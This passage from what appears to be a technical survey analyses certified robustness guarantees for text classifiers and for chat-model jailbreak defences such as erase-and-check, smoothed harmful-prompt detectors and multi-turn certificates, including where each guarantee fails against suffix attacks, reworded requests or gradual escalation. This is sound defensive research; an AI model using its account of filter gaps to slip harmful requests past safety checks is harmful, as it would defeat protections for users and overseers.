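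A certified radius in characters doesn't imply one in words, because a replacement word can have any number of letters. It can still cover some replacements of short words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues certified a network on 1,000 long articles from Fake-News. The network classified 95.90% of the articles correctly, and its certified accuracy at four character edits was 38.50%. Their proof holds for substitutions, so this result covers replacing any one word of up to four letters with another of the same length, such as "true" with "fake". It doesn't cover adding the word "not", which requires inserting characters.

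### CERT-ED and LipsLev on AG-News

This conversion lets us compare two published results. LipsLev, which derives a radius from a limit on how much an edit can change the network's scores, has a certified accuracy of 38.80% at one character edit. *CERT-ED* reports a median radius of 2 word edits at a deletion rate of 80%. A radius of 2 word edits covers any single character edit, so we should compare LipsLev's 38.80% with the share of news items that are both correctly classified and certified at that radius.

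If misclassified items count as zero, a median radius of 2 means that at least half of the items are correctly classified with a radius of at least 2, so certified accuracy at one character edit is at least 50%. The median of 0 at a deletion rate of 99% indicates that misclassified items do count as zero, because the classifier's wrong answers there have large radii. If wrong answers counted with their own radii instead, certified accuracy would still be at least 43.3%, because at most 6.67% of the items are misclassified at the 80% rate.

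For two character edits we need a radius of 4 word edits, which cannot be reached at a deletion rate of 80%. At 90%, the median radius is 4 for the longest quarter of the items, so at least half of that quarter, or about 12.5% of the whole test set, reaches the required radius. This is slightly below LipsLev's 13.93%. The true share is probably higher, since some shorter items will also reach 4, but we can't confirm this from the medians.

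| | CERT-ED | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered items | 93.33% (80% deletion) | 74.80% |
| Certified at one character edit | at least 50% (80% deletion) | 38.80% |
| Certified at two character edits | at least about 12.5% (90% deletion) | 13.93% |
| Guarantee | holds with probability 95% per item | certain for substitutions, unproven for insertions and deletions |
| Model | smoothed RoBERTa, pre-trained on general text | one-layer network that reads characters |
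| Test items | all 7,600 | first 1,000, averaged over three training runs |
| Time per item | 2.4 seconds (90% deletion) | 0.01 seconds |

At one character edit, *CERT-ED* has the higher certified accuracy, and the gap is too large for the difference in test items to explain. Requiring a much smaller failure probability would probably leave only a few more items uncertified, because 4,000 sampled copies are enough for a stricter bound. We can't tell from this comparison whether deletion is a better method than a Lipschitz bound, because the pre-trained model is already more than 18 points ahead on unaltered items.

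LipsLev and *CERT-ED* also treat capital letters differently. LipsLev ignores them, but *CERT-ED* treats "Film" and "film" as different words, so an attacker who capitalises every word of a 38-word item makes up to 38 edits. The conversion therefore holds only for attackers who do not change capitalisation. Lower-casing every text before classification would remove this difference, but would require measuring the accuracy again.

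In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own comparison, deletion smoothing had a certified accuracy of only 4.60% at one character edit, using networks that had not been trained on texts with deletions. The researchers also deleted 90% of the characters rather than whole words, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell from 74.80% to 48.20%.

### Deletions and insertions in Text-CRS

*Text-CRS* covers a deletion only if the deletion stays within two limits, one on the number of word vectors set to zero and one on the total distance that words move. Huang and colleagues calculate how large the second limit must be to cover every way of deleting $r$ words.

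Suppose the text fills all $n$ positions and the attacker deletes the first $r$ words. The $r$ empty vectors each move $n-r$ places towards the end, and the other $n-r$ words each move $r$ places forward. The total is

$$r(n-r)+(n-r)r = 2r(n-r),$$

which is the worst case when $r$ is at most half of $n$. For "the film was good", deleting "the" moves three words by one place and the empty vector by three, so the total is $2\times1\times3=6$.

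The reordering radius in *Text-CRS* is $\lambda(p_A-p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are bounds on the vote shares of the two leading answers. Since $\lambda$ is at most $n$, the number of words in the text, the radius can't exceed $n$ either. Covering one arbitrary deletion requires $2(n-1)\le n$, which is true only if $n\le2$, so the converted radius is 0 for every text of more than two words. For example, deleting the first word of a 43-word news item gives a total of 84, but the radius is at most 43.

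Insertions have the same problem with reordering. They also change the word vectors, and to cover $r$ arbitrary insertions, the limit on that change must be at least $\sqrt r\,D$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two word vectors. Huang and colleagues find that the published radii are all smaller than $D$, so they don't cover even one arbitrary insertion.

The result for deletions is a worst case, and many single deletions give a smaller total. Deleting the word at position $j$ of a full text gives a total of $2(n-j)$, so with a nearly unanimous vote the certificate covers a deletion in the second half of the text. Padding also lowers the total. If the text has $m$ words, the positions after them are already empty, so the empty vector only has to move past the last real word, and the total is at most $2(m-1)$. When the text fills less than half of the $n$ positions, the certificate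 covers any single deletion if the vote's lead is large enough.

The limit of $n$ may also understate what the classifier can guarantee. For insertions and deletions, *Text-CRS* shuffles all the positions at random in every copy, which makes every order equally likely whatever the original order was. Two texts with the same words in different orders therefore have the same vote shares, and the smoothed classifier gives them the same label however far the words moved. By this argument, a deletion certificate needs only the limit on the number of deleted words, without a reordering limit.

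The drawback of this protection is that such a classifier can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Even with this protection, the insertion certificate still fails because of the distance between vectors. And if a text is longer than $n$ words, deleting one word brings in another that the system had cut off, which the deletion certificate doesn't account for.

Zhang and colleagues have a more favourable view of what their radii cover. They describe *Text-CRS* as the first framework to certify reordering, insertion and deletion, and call its radii practical. They read a deletion radius of 2 as a guarantee against deleting up to two words, although their theorem also requires the reordering limit to hold, and they plot the reordering radius separately. They also argue that the insertion certificate applies to all four operations, because each changes the vectors or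 their order. The June 2024 version of their paper predates *CERT-ED* by two months, so it doesn't address the conversion.

Some of their certificates are easy to interpret in the units they use. A synonym radius of 200 on a 50-word text covers replacing every word with any of its four closest synonyms. For insertions, they estimate that a radius of 2 with BERT covers about 53% of cases when the new word is among the five nearest neighbours of the word it is compared with, and about 11% when it is among the 50 nearest. An attacker may also insert a word that isn't a neighbour at all.

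Their main result is an average certified accuracy of 90.2% over 24 combinations of operation, dataset and model, using the best noise level for each. They report it without a radius, so it measures the share of texts that have a certificate of some size, and we can't compare it with a certified accuracy at two word edits.

### Counting the texts that a certificate covers

For sets that don't contain each other, Huang and colleagues propose comparing their sizes. The certified cardinality is the number of different texts that a certificate covers. For substitutions in a text of $n$ words, with a vocabulary of $V$ words, it is

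$$N(r)=\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{n}{i}(V-1)^i ,$$

since we choose $i$ positions and put one of the $V-1$ other words in each. Take a news item of 38 words, a radius of 2 and the paper's vocabulary of 50,265. The largest term is $703\times50{,}264^2\approx1.78\times10^{12}$, or $10^{12.25}$, which matches the median that *CERT-ED* reports for masking on AG-News at 80%.

Word edits are harder to count, because different sequences of edits can produce the same text. The paper uses a lower bound, the number of neighbours of a text that repeats a single word. Such a text has fewer neighbours than any other text of its length. The exact number is typically about ten times as large. For our 38-word item and two edits, the bound is about $10^{12.75}$, three times the number for two substitutions, because two substitutions, one substitution with one insertion, and two insertions each contribute a similar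 number of texts.

The largest difference in the main results is on SatNews at 95%, where the median is $10^{54.76}$ for deletion and $10^{47.09}$ for masking. A factor of $10^{7.67}$ sounds enormous, but most of it comes from a single extra word of radius. For an article of 385 words, the average length in that dataset, we get:

| Certificate | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| 7 substitutions | $10^{47.28}$ |
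| 8 substitutions | $10^{53.66}$ |
| 8 word edits (lower bound) | $10^{54.65}$ |

Adding the eighth word multiplies the number by $10^{6.4}$, and allowing insertions and deletions multiplies it by only another ten. The small remainder is there because the two medians fall on articles of different lengths. The paper also states that, on SatNews, deletion certifies sets up to $10^{10}$ times as large as masking does at the same accuracy. At this text length, a factor of $10^{10}$ corresponds to between one and two extra words.

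Nearly all of the texts in these totals are gibberish like "the carburettor was thirteen", which few attackers would want to send. Suppose that each word in the news item has 100 replacements that leave the sentence readable, which is a generous assumption for words like "the". Then about four in a million of the texts with two changed words are readable, and the share falls to about $2\times10^{-22}$ with eight changed words.

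The choice of vocabulary also affects the count. The figure of 50,265 is the number of tokens in RoBERTa, many of which are fragments of words, but the attacker in these experiments can use any string without spaces. If the vocabulary were ten times as large, each extra word of radius would multiply the number of texts by a further factor of ten, and the gap on SatNews would grow from $10^{7.67}$ to about $10^{8.67}$ without any change to either classifier.

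Cardinality also depends on both the radius and the length of the text. Eleven substitutions in a 127-word email give about $10^{67.06}$ texts, and so do ten substitutions in a 462-word email. On Spam-assassin at 95%, the median radius is 11 for masking and 10 for deletion, but their median cardinalities are almost the same, at $10^{67.06}$ and $10^{67.04}$.

A defence can have a larger count and still not cover the attack. On AG-News at 90%, masking covers $10^{22.91}$ texts and deletion $10^{18.65}$, so by this measure masking is about 18,000 times better, although it doesn't cover even one inserted word. Deletions also add little to the count, since at most 38 of the roughly 3.9 million texts within one edit of a 38-word item come from deleting a word. Excluding them all would lower a certificate's count by about one text in 100,000, but Zhang and colleagues report that InputReduction,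 an attack that only deletes words, reduced accuracy by an average of 51.78%.

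## What certificates for chat models measure

A chat model writes free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, and two good answers to the same question rarely match word for word. Before anyone can certify such a model, they have to pick a yes-or-no property that must stay constant. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* sets out three candidates for safety:

- A separate detector keeps flagging a harmful prompt.
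- The model doesn't start its answer with "sure", the opening that many attacks try to force.
- A judge finds the answer safe.

The last option is the most general, because the judge can check any property, but the researchers expect it to be hard to certify in practice and choose the detector. (*CluCERT* instead holds constant the answer to a maths problem.)

When the property is about safety, the test set usually contains only harmful prompts, and certified accuracy is the share of them that the system provably catches in every allowed version. A system that refuses every request would score 100% at any radius, so the figure means little without the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts.

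### A filter that checks shortened prompts

Many attacks add tokens to a harmful request so that the model no longer treats it as harmful. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defend against this with a procedure called erase-and-check. A filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a chosen number $d$. If the filter flags any of these versions, the system labels the prompt harmful.

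Suppose an attacker adds $l$ tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, with $l\le d$. Removing the last $l$ tokens restores the original prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the system must also flag the attacked version, whatever the added tokens are. Kumar and colleagues therefore only had to run the filter on unaltered harmful prompts to find the certified accuracy.

A filter made by prompting the language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 requests in its test set. These detection rates are also the certified accuracies for adversarial text of any length up to $d$. With only 120 requests, the 95% interval for DistilBERT extends down to 97%. Because Llama 2's answers vary randomly, its 92% is an average detection probability and doesn't show which requests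 the system will catch.

The average certified radius is useless here. Every request that the filter reliably flags gets a radius of $d$, so a filter with 92% accuracy has an average radius of $0.92d$. The same filter therefore averages 18.4 tokens for $d=20$ and 184 for $d=200$.

The procedure needs only one flagged version to label a prompt harmful because its guarantee covers only harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues leave out harmless prompts because few users would want to make their own prompts look harmful. They show that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts would give a weaker guarantee. With $d=20$, it could certify at most 10 added tokens, and fewer for many requests.

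### The cost in false alarms and computing time

A larger $d$ gives the filter more versions of each harmless prompt to flag by mistake. The guarantee makes some of these false alarms unavoidable. If the filter flags "How do I steal a car?", erase-and-check must also flag "How do I steal a car in a video game?", because erasing "in a video game" leaves the first question.

In tests with up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the system passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts so that it would learn to pass them.

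They also extend the method to attackers who insert one block of tokens anywhere, or scatter single tokens through the prompt. The system then has to erase every possible block or every possible combination. The certified accuracy stays the same, but the computing time rises quickly. These are the results with DistilBERT:

| Tokens the attacker may add | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
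|---|---|---|
| One block of up to 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block of up to 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| One block of up to 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Up to 2, scattered | 100% | 0.32 |
| Up to 4, scattered | 100% | 4.59 |
| Up to 6, scattered | 99.2% | 28.11 |

These figures come from very short prompts. The harmless ones average 14 tokens and none has more than 30, which explains why raising the block length from 20 to 30 takes no extra time. A 14-token prompt has 6,476 versions with up to six tokens erased, while a 100-token prompt has about 1.3 billion. The harmless prompts were also easy to recognise as harmless, since ChatGPT wrote them on request and they typically ask about topics like solar energy or Marie Curie. We expect more false alarms on longer prompts and on harmless questions about crime or weapons.

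Kumar and colleagues also propose faster variants that give up the guarantee. One variant, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of attacked requests in under 0.03 seconds each. The attacks came from GCG, a program that searches for effective suffixes. Later papers have not always distinguished these variants from the full procedure. The *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* calls erase-and-check a heuristic and lists no certified figures for it, although the full procedure has a proof.

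The guarantee covers only text added to the original request. It doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request or if the added text changes the request's tokens.

### A smoothed detector with a very low threshold

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* applies the same one-sided idea to randomized smoothing. The base model is a language model instructed to detect harmful requests. To make each random copy of a prompt, the method masks each token, or replaces it with a random one, with probability $\beta$. The smoothed detector flags the prompt if the base model flags at least a share $\tau$ of the copies. The researchers set $\tau$ to $4.6\times10^{-5}$, or 46 copies in a million, whereas a majority vote would use $\tau=0.5$.

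As with deletion, an attacker who substitutes $r$ tokens can affect a share $1-\beta^r$ of the masked copies. If the base model flags a share $p$ of the original's copies, the certificate holds when

$$p-(1-\beta^r)\ge\tau .$$

Even if $p$ is 1, $\beta^r$ must be at least $\tau$, so the radius has an upper limit. We calculated the limits below. The averages are for masking in the paper's "suffix-attack" setting, with Llama-3-8B as the detector.

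| Masking probability | Ceiling with a majority vote | Ceiling with the low threshold | Reported average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4 | 3.87 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 7 | 6.57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14 | 12.35 |

The averages are between 88% and 97% of the ceiling, so they mostly reflect the choice of $\beta$ and $\tau$. At $\beta=1$ the paper reports an infinite average, because the detector then uses only the part of the prompt that smoothing leaves unchanged, and an attacker's changes elsewhere cannot affect its decision.

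In this setting, the first ten tokens of each request stay fixed, and the attacker can't change them either. AdvBench requests average about 16 tokens by Kumar and colleagues' count, so the detector always has more than half of a typical request. The certificate covers the rest of the request and the 20 repetitions of a padding string that follow it.

The radius of 6.57 (6.41 with random replacement) counts substituted tokens within this region, not the length of a suffix that the detector can withstand. A six-token suffix would count as six substitutions only if it overwrote padding and left the total length unchanged. The researchers state that the radius doesn't certify robustness to an arbitrary suffix, and the suffixes in their attack experiments are 20 tokens long.

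Smoothing the whole request, with $\beta=0.1$, gives lower averages. GPT-4o reaches 2.02 tokens with random replacement and 2.00 with masking, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 50 requests. Vicuna-7B, an older open model, reaches about 1 token.

A radius near 2 may be the most we should want for such short requests. The researchers estimated by hand how many tokens of each request an attacker would have to replace to remove its harmful meaning. On average, the largest radius within which every altered version of a request stays harmful was 2.12. Repeating each request five times raised that estimate to 14.60, because the attacker would have to remove the meaning from every repetition. The repetition also raised the average certified radius for Llama-3-8B from 1.06 to 6.62 (with random replacement at $\beta=0.25$). A benchmark with longer, more repetitive requests can therefore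 produce a larger radius from the same detector.

Three other conditions affect how useful these figures are:

- The threshold has to keep false alarms low. The researchers calibrated it on harmless prompts from the benchmark MT-Bench, but they caution that this isn't an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. When they raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in six whole-request set-ups, the average radius fell to zero.
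- Each certificate used a million copies and a 99% confidence level. With 10,000 copies, the average for masking in the same six set-ups would drop from 1.64 to 1.39.
- The certificate concerns the exact share of flagged copies, which a running system has to estimate. If an attack pushes that share down to the threshold, the system needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance of finding even one flagged copy.

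Attacks help little in judging how conservative the certificates are. The researchers built a stronger attack and ran it with 20-token suffixes on chat models behind various defences. Refusal rates fell close to zero with most of the non-random defences but stayed at 82% to 86% with random token replacement. The researchers don't believe the true robustness is that high, since 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. They think the randomness made it harder to find successful suffixes without removing the weaknesses.

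### A majority vote with the wrong threshold

The *Provable Defense Framework* keeps a chat model's decision to refuse or comply constant. Its random copies hide part of the user's text but always leave the system's instructions intact. A language model isn't used to such gaps, so the framework includes fine-tuning, called noise-augmented alignment, that teaches it to recognise harmful requests from the remaining words. The smoothed model then makes whichever decision the majority of the copies produce.

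Let $q$ be the share of copies that hide every token the attacker changed. The attacker may turn the votes of all the others, so by the earlier masking argument the decision is safe if its lead is greater than

$$2(1-q)=2-2q .$$

The proof in the February 2026 version reaches this result, but the theorem and the algorithm give the threshold as $1-2q$, which is 1 lower than in the proof.

At $q=0.5$ the printed rule certifies any majority. Suppose 510 of 1,000 copies vote to refuse, and the attacker changes a token that appears in 500 of them. If 11 of those 500 switch from refusing, the decision reverses. The correct rule certifies nothing at $q=0.5$, because it requires a lead greater than 1, which is impossible.

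The correct rule gives the largest possible radius for each share of visible tokens. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Visible tokens | Reported median radius | Largest radius by the correct rule | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

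The researchers recommend the 70% setting because it barely reduces accuracy, but the proof doesn't support any radius at that setting. The settings that can have a certificate reduce accuracy much more.

The misprint doesn't fully explain the results. The main experiments report an average radius of 14.6 tokens at 70%, with 100,000 copies and $\alpha=0.001$. By our calculation, even the printed rule can't give more than 7 tokens with these settings, however good the model is. The reported certified accuracy also varies with the attack program, from 88.7% to 90.1%. A certificate for an unaltered prompt can't depend on the attack, so these figures may describe prompts that an attack had already changed.

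The defence may still work well in practice. It reduced the success rate of GCG from 84.2% to 1.2%, and this result doesn't rely on the theorem. A lower threshold could also restore some of the guarantee. If the system refused whenever at least 46 copies in a million produced a refusal, the ceiling at 70% visible tokens would be 8 instead of 0. This change would require measuring how many harmless requests the system then refuses.

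### Conversations with several turns

An attacker in a chat can send many messages and adapt each one to the previous answer. If a model stays safe in each turn with a probability of at least 0.95, we can only guarantee a probability of $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$ that it stays safe for all ten turns of a ten-turn chat. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this bound in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*.

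One method represents each conversation so far as a vector and sorts the vectors into clusters. One lower bound covers turns that stay within a cluster, and another covers moves between clusters. Multiplying these along the worst path gives a bound for the whole conversation. The method also uses a property called persistence, which means that, with probability at least $b$, a turn is safe and the conversation keeps at least a fixed fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. The probability that all $k$ turns are safe is then at least $b^k$.

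The reported bound for GPT-4o is 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten, compared with 0.44 and 0.20 from simple multiplication. For Llama 2, the bound falls from 0.36 over five turns to 0.02 over twenty. Each bound is the minimum probability that every answer in the conversation is safe, for an attacker with a fixed limit, rather than a radius or a certified accuracy.

Each message must stay within five character edits of a reference text, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes the subject or rewrites a message. The researchers point this out, and also test a scripted version of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over several turns. GPT-4o stayed safe for ten turns in 62% of those trials, which is above the bound of 0.32. But they write that the original Crescendo succeeds almost every time against deployed models in fewer than ten turns, so that bound can't hold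 for attackers with that much freedom.

The published figures aren't proven lower bounds, even within five edits. The definition of persistence requires $b$ to hold for every safe state of the conversation and every allowed message, but Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 sampled pairs of states and messages per cluster. Although they correct for sampling error, the result is still an average, and the proof requires a worst case. Zeng and colleagues' factor $\beta$ has the same problem.

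The clusters also fall short of the theorem's requirement that they cover all safe states. The researchers built them from 500 safe conversations and set each cluster's boundary at the 90th percentile of distances from its centre, which leaves about a tenth of the states outside their own cluster. They acknowledge that an attack may lead to states that the clusters don't cover.

One comparison in the paper also contradicts its formulas. For a path with $m$ moves between clusters, the final bound, which combines clusters with persistence, equals the bound from clusters alone multiplied by $b^m$. Since $b$ is at most 1, the combined bound can't be larger than the bound from clusters alone. Yet for Llama 2 over five turns, the paper reports 0.36 for the combination and 0.34 for clusters alone.

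### Probabilities over a distribution of prompts

*Lumos* bounds how often a model responds acceptably to randomly drawn prompts. Its certificate has no radius and does not bound worst-case behaviour. *Lumos* argues that some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs, and that no stronger guarantee is attainable in practice.

In one experiment, Qwen-VL, a model that also processes images, received prompts with driving scenes that showed a right turn in the rain. The upper bound on the probability of a safe answer was 10%. In another, the lower bound on the probability that Qwen-3 (4B) would reveal a private email address was 24%, at 95% confidence.

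Bad results like these also put a lower bound on the worst case. If a model reveals the address 24% of the time on average, at least one prompt in the distribution must elicit it at least that often. A low average doesn't rule out prompts that elicit the address much more often.

A single prompt can also have a lower and an upper bound, because a chat model may answer it differently each time. For the privacy experiment, *Lumos* combined sampling with *BEAVER*, which checks the answers that a model can generate to one prompt. Suppose the checked answers have a total probability of 90%, made up of 20% for answers that reveal the address and 70% for answers that don't. The remaining 10% may or may not reveal it, so the chance of a leak on this prompt is between 20% and 30%. These bounds are certain, but they apply only to that exact prompt, and changing one word means repeating the check.

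*Lumos* can also describe conversations. One specification links related harmful questions in a network and follows random paths through it, asking one question per turn. The result is a bound on how often such conversations end in a harmful answer. An attacker who chooses each question after reading the previous answer may succeed more often than a random path does.

### What each figure leaves out

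The table lists what each guarantee would cover if its assumptions held.

| Method | What must stay constant | Changes covered | Errors the figure omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | The "harmful" label on a prompt that the filter flags | Up to $d$ added tokens | False alarms, and harmful requests in new wording |
| Smoothed detector with a low threshold | A flag on at least 46 copies in a million | Substituted tokens, in one setting only after the first ten | False alarms, insertions and deletions, and mistakes from using too few copies |
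| Noise-augmented alignment | The majority decision to refuse | Substituted tokens in the user's text, but none at 50% visible tokens or more | Refusals of harmless requests, insertions and deletions |
| Multi-turn certificate | Safe answers in all $k$ turns, with a minimum probability | Up to five character edits per message | Rewritten messages, and harmful answers that the automatic judge misses |
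| Guarantee over a distribution | Nothing, since the figure is an average | Random prompts from the chosen distribution | Failures on prompts that an attacker picks |

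## Deciding whether two published figures can be compared

Two published figures can differ because one defence is better or because the researchers measured the defences differently. Few pairs of figures come from identical set-ups, but we can often still compare them if we know whether each difference in set-up raises or lowers the result.

Suppose defence A has an average certified radius of 2.5 and defence B has 2.2, but B's average leaves out misclassified texts and A's includes them. Leaving them out can only raise an average, so A's lead would be at least as large if both averages included them. If B had 2.5 and A had 2.2, we couldn't tell which was better, because B's lead might come only from leaving those texts out.

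### Nine questions

The table lists, in order, the questions to ask about a pair of figures. If the answer to a question is the same for both figures, they are comparable on that point. The middle column gives differences that raise a figure without improving the defence. If one of these applies only to the lower figure, the higher figure's lead stands. If it applies to the higher figure, the comparison fails unless the effect is clearly smaller than the gap. The last column gives differences that could raise or lower a figure, and because it isn't known which, they make the two figures incomparable.

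| Question | Raises the figure | Rules out a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What kind of result is it? | Accuracy under attack in place of certified accuracy, for the same changes | An average over random inputs |
| 2. Which changes does it cover, in what unit? | A perturbation set that lies inside the other one | Two sets of which neither contains the other |
| 3. Does the proof cover the system that ran? | A factor $\beta$ below 1 without proof, or a loop that returns the first failing radius | A radius for a shortened version of the text |
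| 4. Which texts did the researchers test? | | Different datasets or different mixes of lengths |
| 5. Which base model did they use, and how did they train it? | | Different models, if the aim is to compare methods |
| 6. What was the smoothing rate? | | Different rates, if the aim is to compare methods |
| 7. How many copies, and what failure probability? | More copies or a larger $\alpha$ | |
| 8. How do errors and abstentions count? | Leaving them out of an average | Unstated treatment |
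| 9. Which summary is it? | | An average against a median |

How much questions 5 and 6 matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing between two finished systems can accept different base models and smoothing rates, because both are part of what they would deploy. But finding out whether masking or deletion is the better method requires the same base model and smoothing rate, because otherwise the worse method may score higher just from being paired with the better model.

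Many comparisons can be ruled out at the second question. On AG-News, for example, Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 5 word substitutions, and LipsLev has a certified accuracy of 38.80% at one character edit. Neither set of changes contains the other, so the two figures cannot be compared.

Papers can use different names for the same measure. *Certified Robustness in NLP Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Rocamora et al., 2024), an earlier version of the LipsLev paper, calls the 38.80% "verified accuracy", which means certified accuracy. Units can also make a gap look larger than it is. *AdaptDel* (Huang et al.) reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts that a certificate covers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, that is roughly five more words of radius for a text of a few hundred words.

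### Three results for one defence

RanMASK, the masking method from Zeng and colleagues, has three published results on AG-News: a median of 5 words in their own paper, a median of 4 in *CERT-ED*, and an average of 2.78 in *CluCERT*. The three results come from differing set-ups.

| | Zeng and colleagues | Rerun for *CERT-ED* | Rerun for *CluCERT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | median 5 | median 4 | average 2.78 |
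| Accuracy on unaltered texts | 91.1% | 92.43% | not given for this model |
| Masking rate | 90% | 90% | not stated |
| Test texts | 1,000 at random | all 7,600 | 2,000 at random |
| Text that the radius refers to | whole item | whole item | item shortened by a language model |
| Base model | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | GPT-3.5 |
| Training on masked texts | up to 20 passes through the data | up to 200 passes, with early stopping | none |
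| Copies for the bound | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Failure probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Factor $\beta$ | vote share | not stated | vote share |
| Radius that the loop returns | first that fails, as printed | not stated | not stated for this baseline |
| Errors | rank below zero | apparently count as zero | not stated |

Some of the differences can't explain the one-word gap between the medians of 5 and 4. At an observed vote share of 90.7%, using 4,000 copies instead of 5,000 lowers the bound by less than 0.1 percentage points. The treatment of errors doesn't matter either, because both classifiers get far more than half of the items right.

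Weaker training in the rerun is also unlikely to explain the difference. The rerun was more accurate at all three masking rates the two papers share: 93.91% against 92.0% at 80% masking, 92.43% against 91.1% at 90%, and 88.86% against 85.8% at 95%. Yet its median was one word lower at each rate. An unusual sample of 1,000 items could shift a median by one word, but to explain the difference it would have to do so at all three rates.

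The remaining possible explanations involve the loop and the factor $\beta$. To see how well each fits, we treat a 40-word item as typical and assume that both programs had the same lower bound on its vote share. The next table gives the range of lower bounds that would produce both published medians under three possible explanations. In all three, the original program sets $\beta$ to the vote share, as Zeng and colleagues say they did.

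| Masking rate | Medians, original and rerun | Correct loop, rerun with $\beta=1$ | Faulty loop, rerun with $\beta=1$ | Faulty loop, rerun with $\beta$ = vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 and 2 | 0.996 to 0.998 | 0.864 to 0.996 | 0.786 to 0.996 |
| 90% | 5 and 4 | 0.873 to 0.927 | 0.855 to 0.873 | 0.776 to 0.873 |
| 95% | 5 and 4 | 0.692 to 0.695 | none | 0.619 to 0.655 |

The most likely explanation is that the original program returned the first failing radius and that both programs used $\beta$. This fits easily at every rate, because the two programs would then differ by exactly one word on every text. With a correct loop, the vote share would have to fall in a very narrow range at both 80% and 95%. A faulty loop would also explain the impossible medians noted earlier. The evidence is circumstantial, because real items vary in length and the two trained models had different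 vote shares.

If the explanation is right, the rerun's median of 4 isn't fully proven either. With the safe value $\beta=1$, a lower bound between 0.776 and 0.873 gives a radius of 4 if it is above 0.855 and 3 otherwise. Deletion has a median of 3 on the same items, so masking's one-word lead over deletion may not exist when the attacker can only substitute words.

The papers don't give enough detail to settle this, but checking the code could. Zeng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both give addresses for public repositories. Ji and colleagues state that they built the code for their self-denoising method on RanMASK's, so if RanMASK's code contained the faulty loop, their radii may also be one word too large.

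The average of 2.78 is consistent with both medians, although it is much lower. If the median is 5, at least half of the texts have a radius of 5 or more, so the average is at least 2.5 even if all the others have a radius of zero. The average also limits the median, which is never more than one standard deviation away from it. The coefficient of variation in *CluCERT* gives a standard deviation of 2.45, so the median in that experiment could be anything from 1 to 5.

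Even if we knew the median, we could not compare the result with the other two. The radius refers to a shortened text, and Wang and colleagues state neither its length nor the masking rate. GPT-3.5 had no training on masked texts, which probably lowered the vote shares. Shortening the text could have raised or lowered them, since it leaves fewer words to mask but keeps the informative ones. The smaller number of copies matters little, because 1,000 unanimous votes still give a lower bound of 0.997, which is enough for the largest possible radius in our 40-word example.

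### The comparison in CluCERT

Figures from one table usually share more of their set-up than figures from different papers. Wang and colleagues report these averages on AG-News:

| Method | Average radius | Lead over the row above | 95% margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 2.78 | | |
| Self-denoising | 3.08 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CluCERT | 3.51 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

All three methods used the same model, shortening step and number of copies. We calculated the margins as we did for the clustering step, and both leads are too large to be sampling error.

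CluCERT's lead still fails the third question, because the masking proof doesn't cover CluCERT's replacement and clustering steps. The table therefore isn't evidence that CluCERT certifies more than the other two defences. A sound calculation might give it a much smaller radius or none.

The comparison between RanMASK and self-denoising is more useful. Filling the gaps from the visible words alone is sound, and both methods used the same approximation for $\beta$. The lead of 0.30 suggests that filling the gaps helps a model that has never been trained on masked texts. But in our 40-word example, $\beta$ adds either nothing or a whole word to a text's radius, depending on the vote share, so it may have raised one average more than the other. Only a recalculation with $\beta=1$ would show how much of the lead remains. Both radii also refer to the shortened text, so we can't learn from either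 how many words an attacker could change in the original.

The table doesn't give accuracy on unaltered texts. A second table in the paper gives accuracies, such as 84.3% for CluCERT and 82.3% for RanMASK on AG-News, but these are for Vicuna, so readers shouldn't pair them with the radii, which are for GPT-3.5. Readers also can't check whether a constant classifier would get a high average radius, because that depends on the masking rate and the shortened length.

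### Certified figures beside attack results

Papers often print certified accuracy next to accuracy under attack. For the same classifier, texts, perturbation set and radius, these are lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, so one defence is more robust than another if its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack. For example, if defence A has a certified accuracy of 60% at two word edits and an attack within two edits leaves defence B at 55%, A is more robust at that radius. If the attack leaves B at 65%, the figures don't show which is more robust, because a stronger attack might bring B below 60%.

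The attack often has no fixed radius. *CERT-ED* gives a median certified radius of 3 words on AG-News at a deletion rate of 90%, so certified accuracy at three edits is at least 50%. The same defence was 67.9% accurate when attacked with the program Clare. The true accuracy at three edits could be higher than 67.9%, because Clare may have needed more than three edits for many of its successes, and those texts may be safe at three. To get an upper bound for three edits, the researchers would have to count only the successes that used three edits or fewer.

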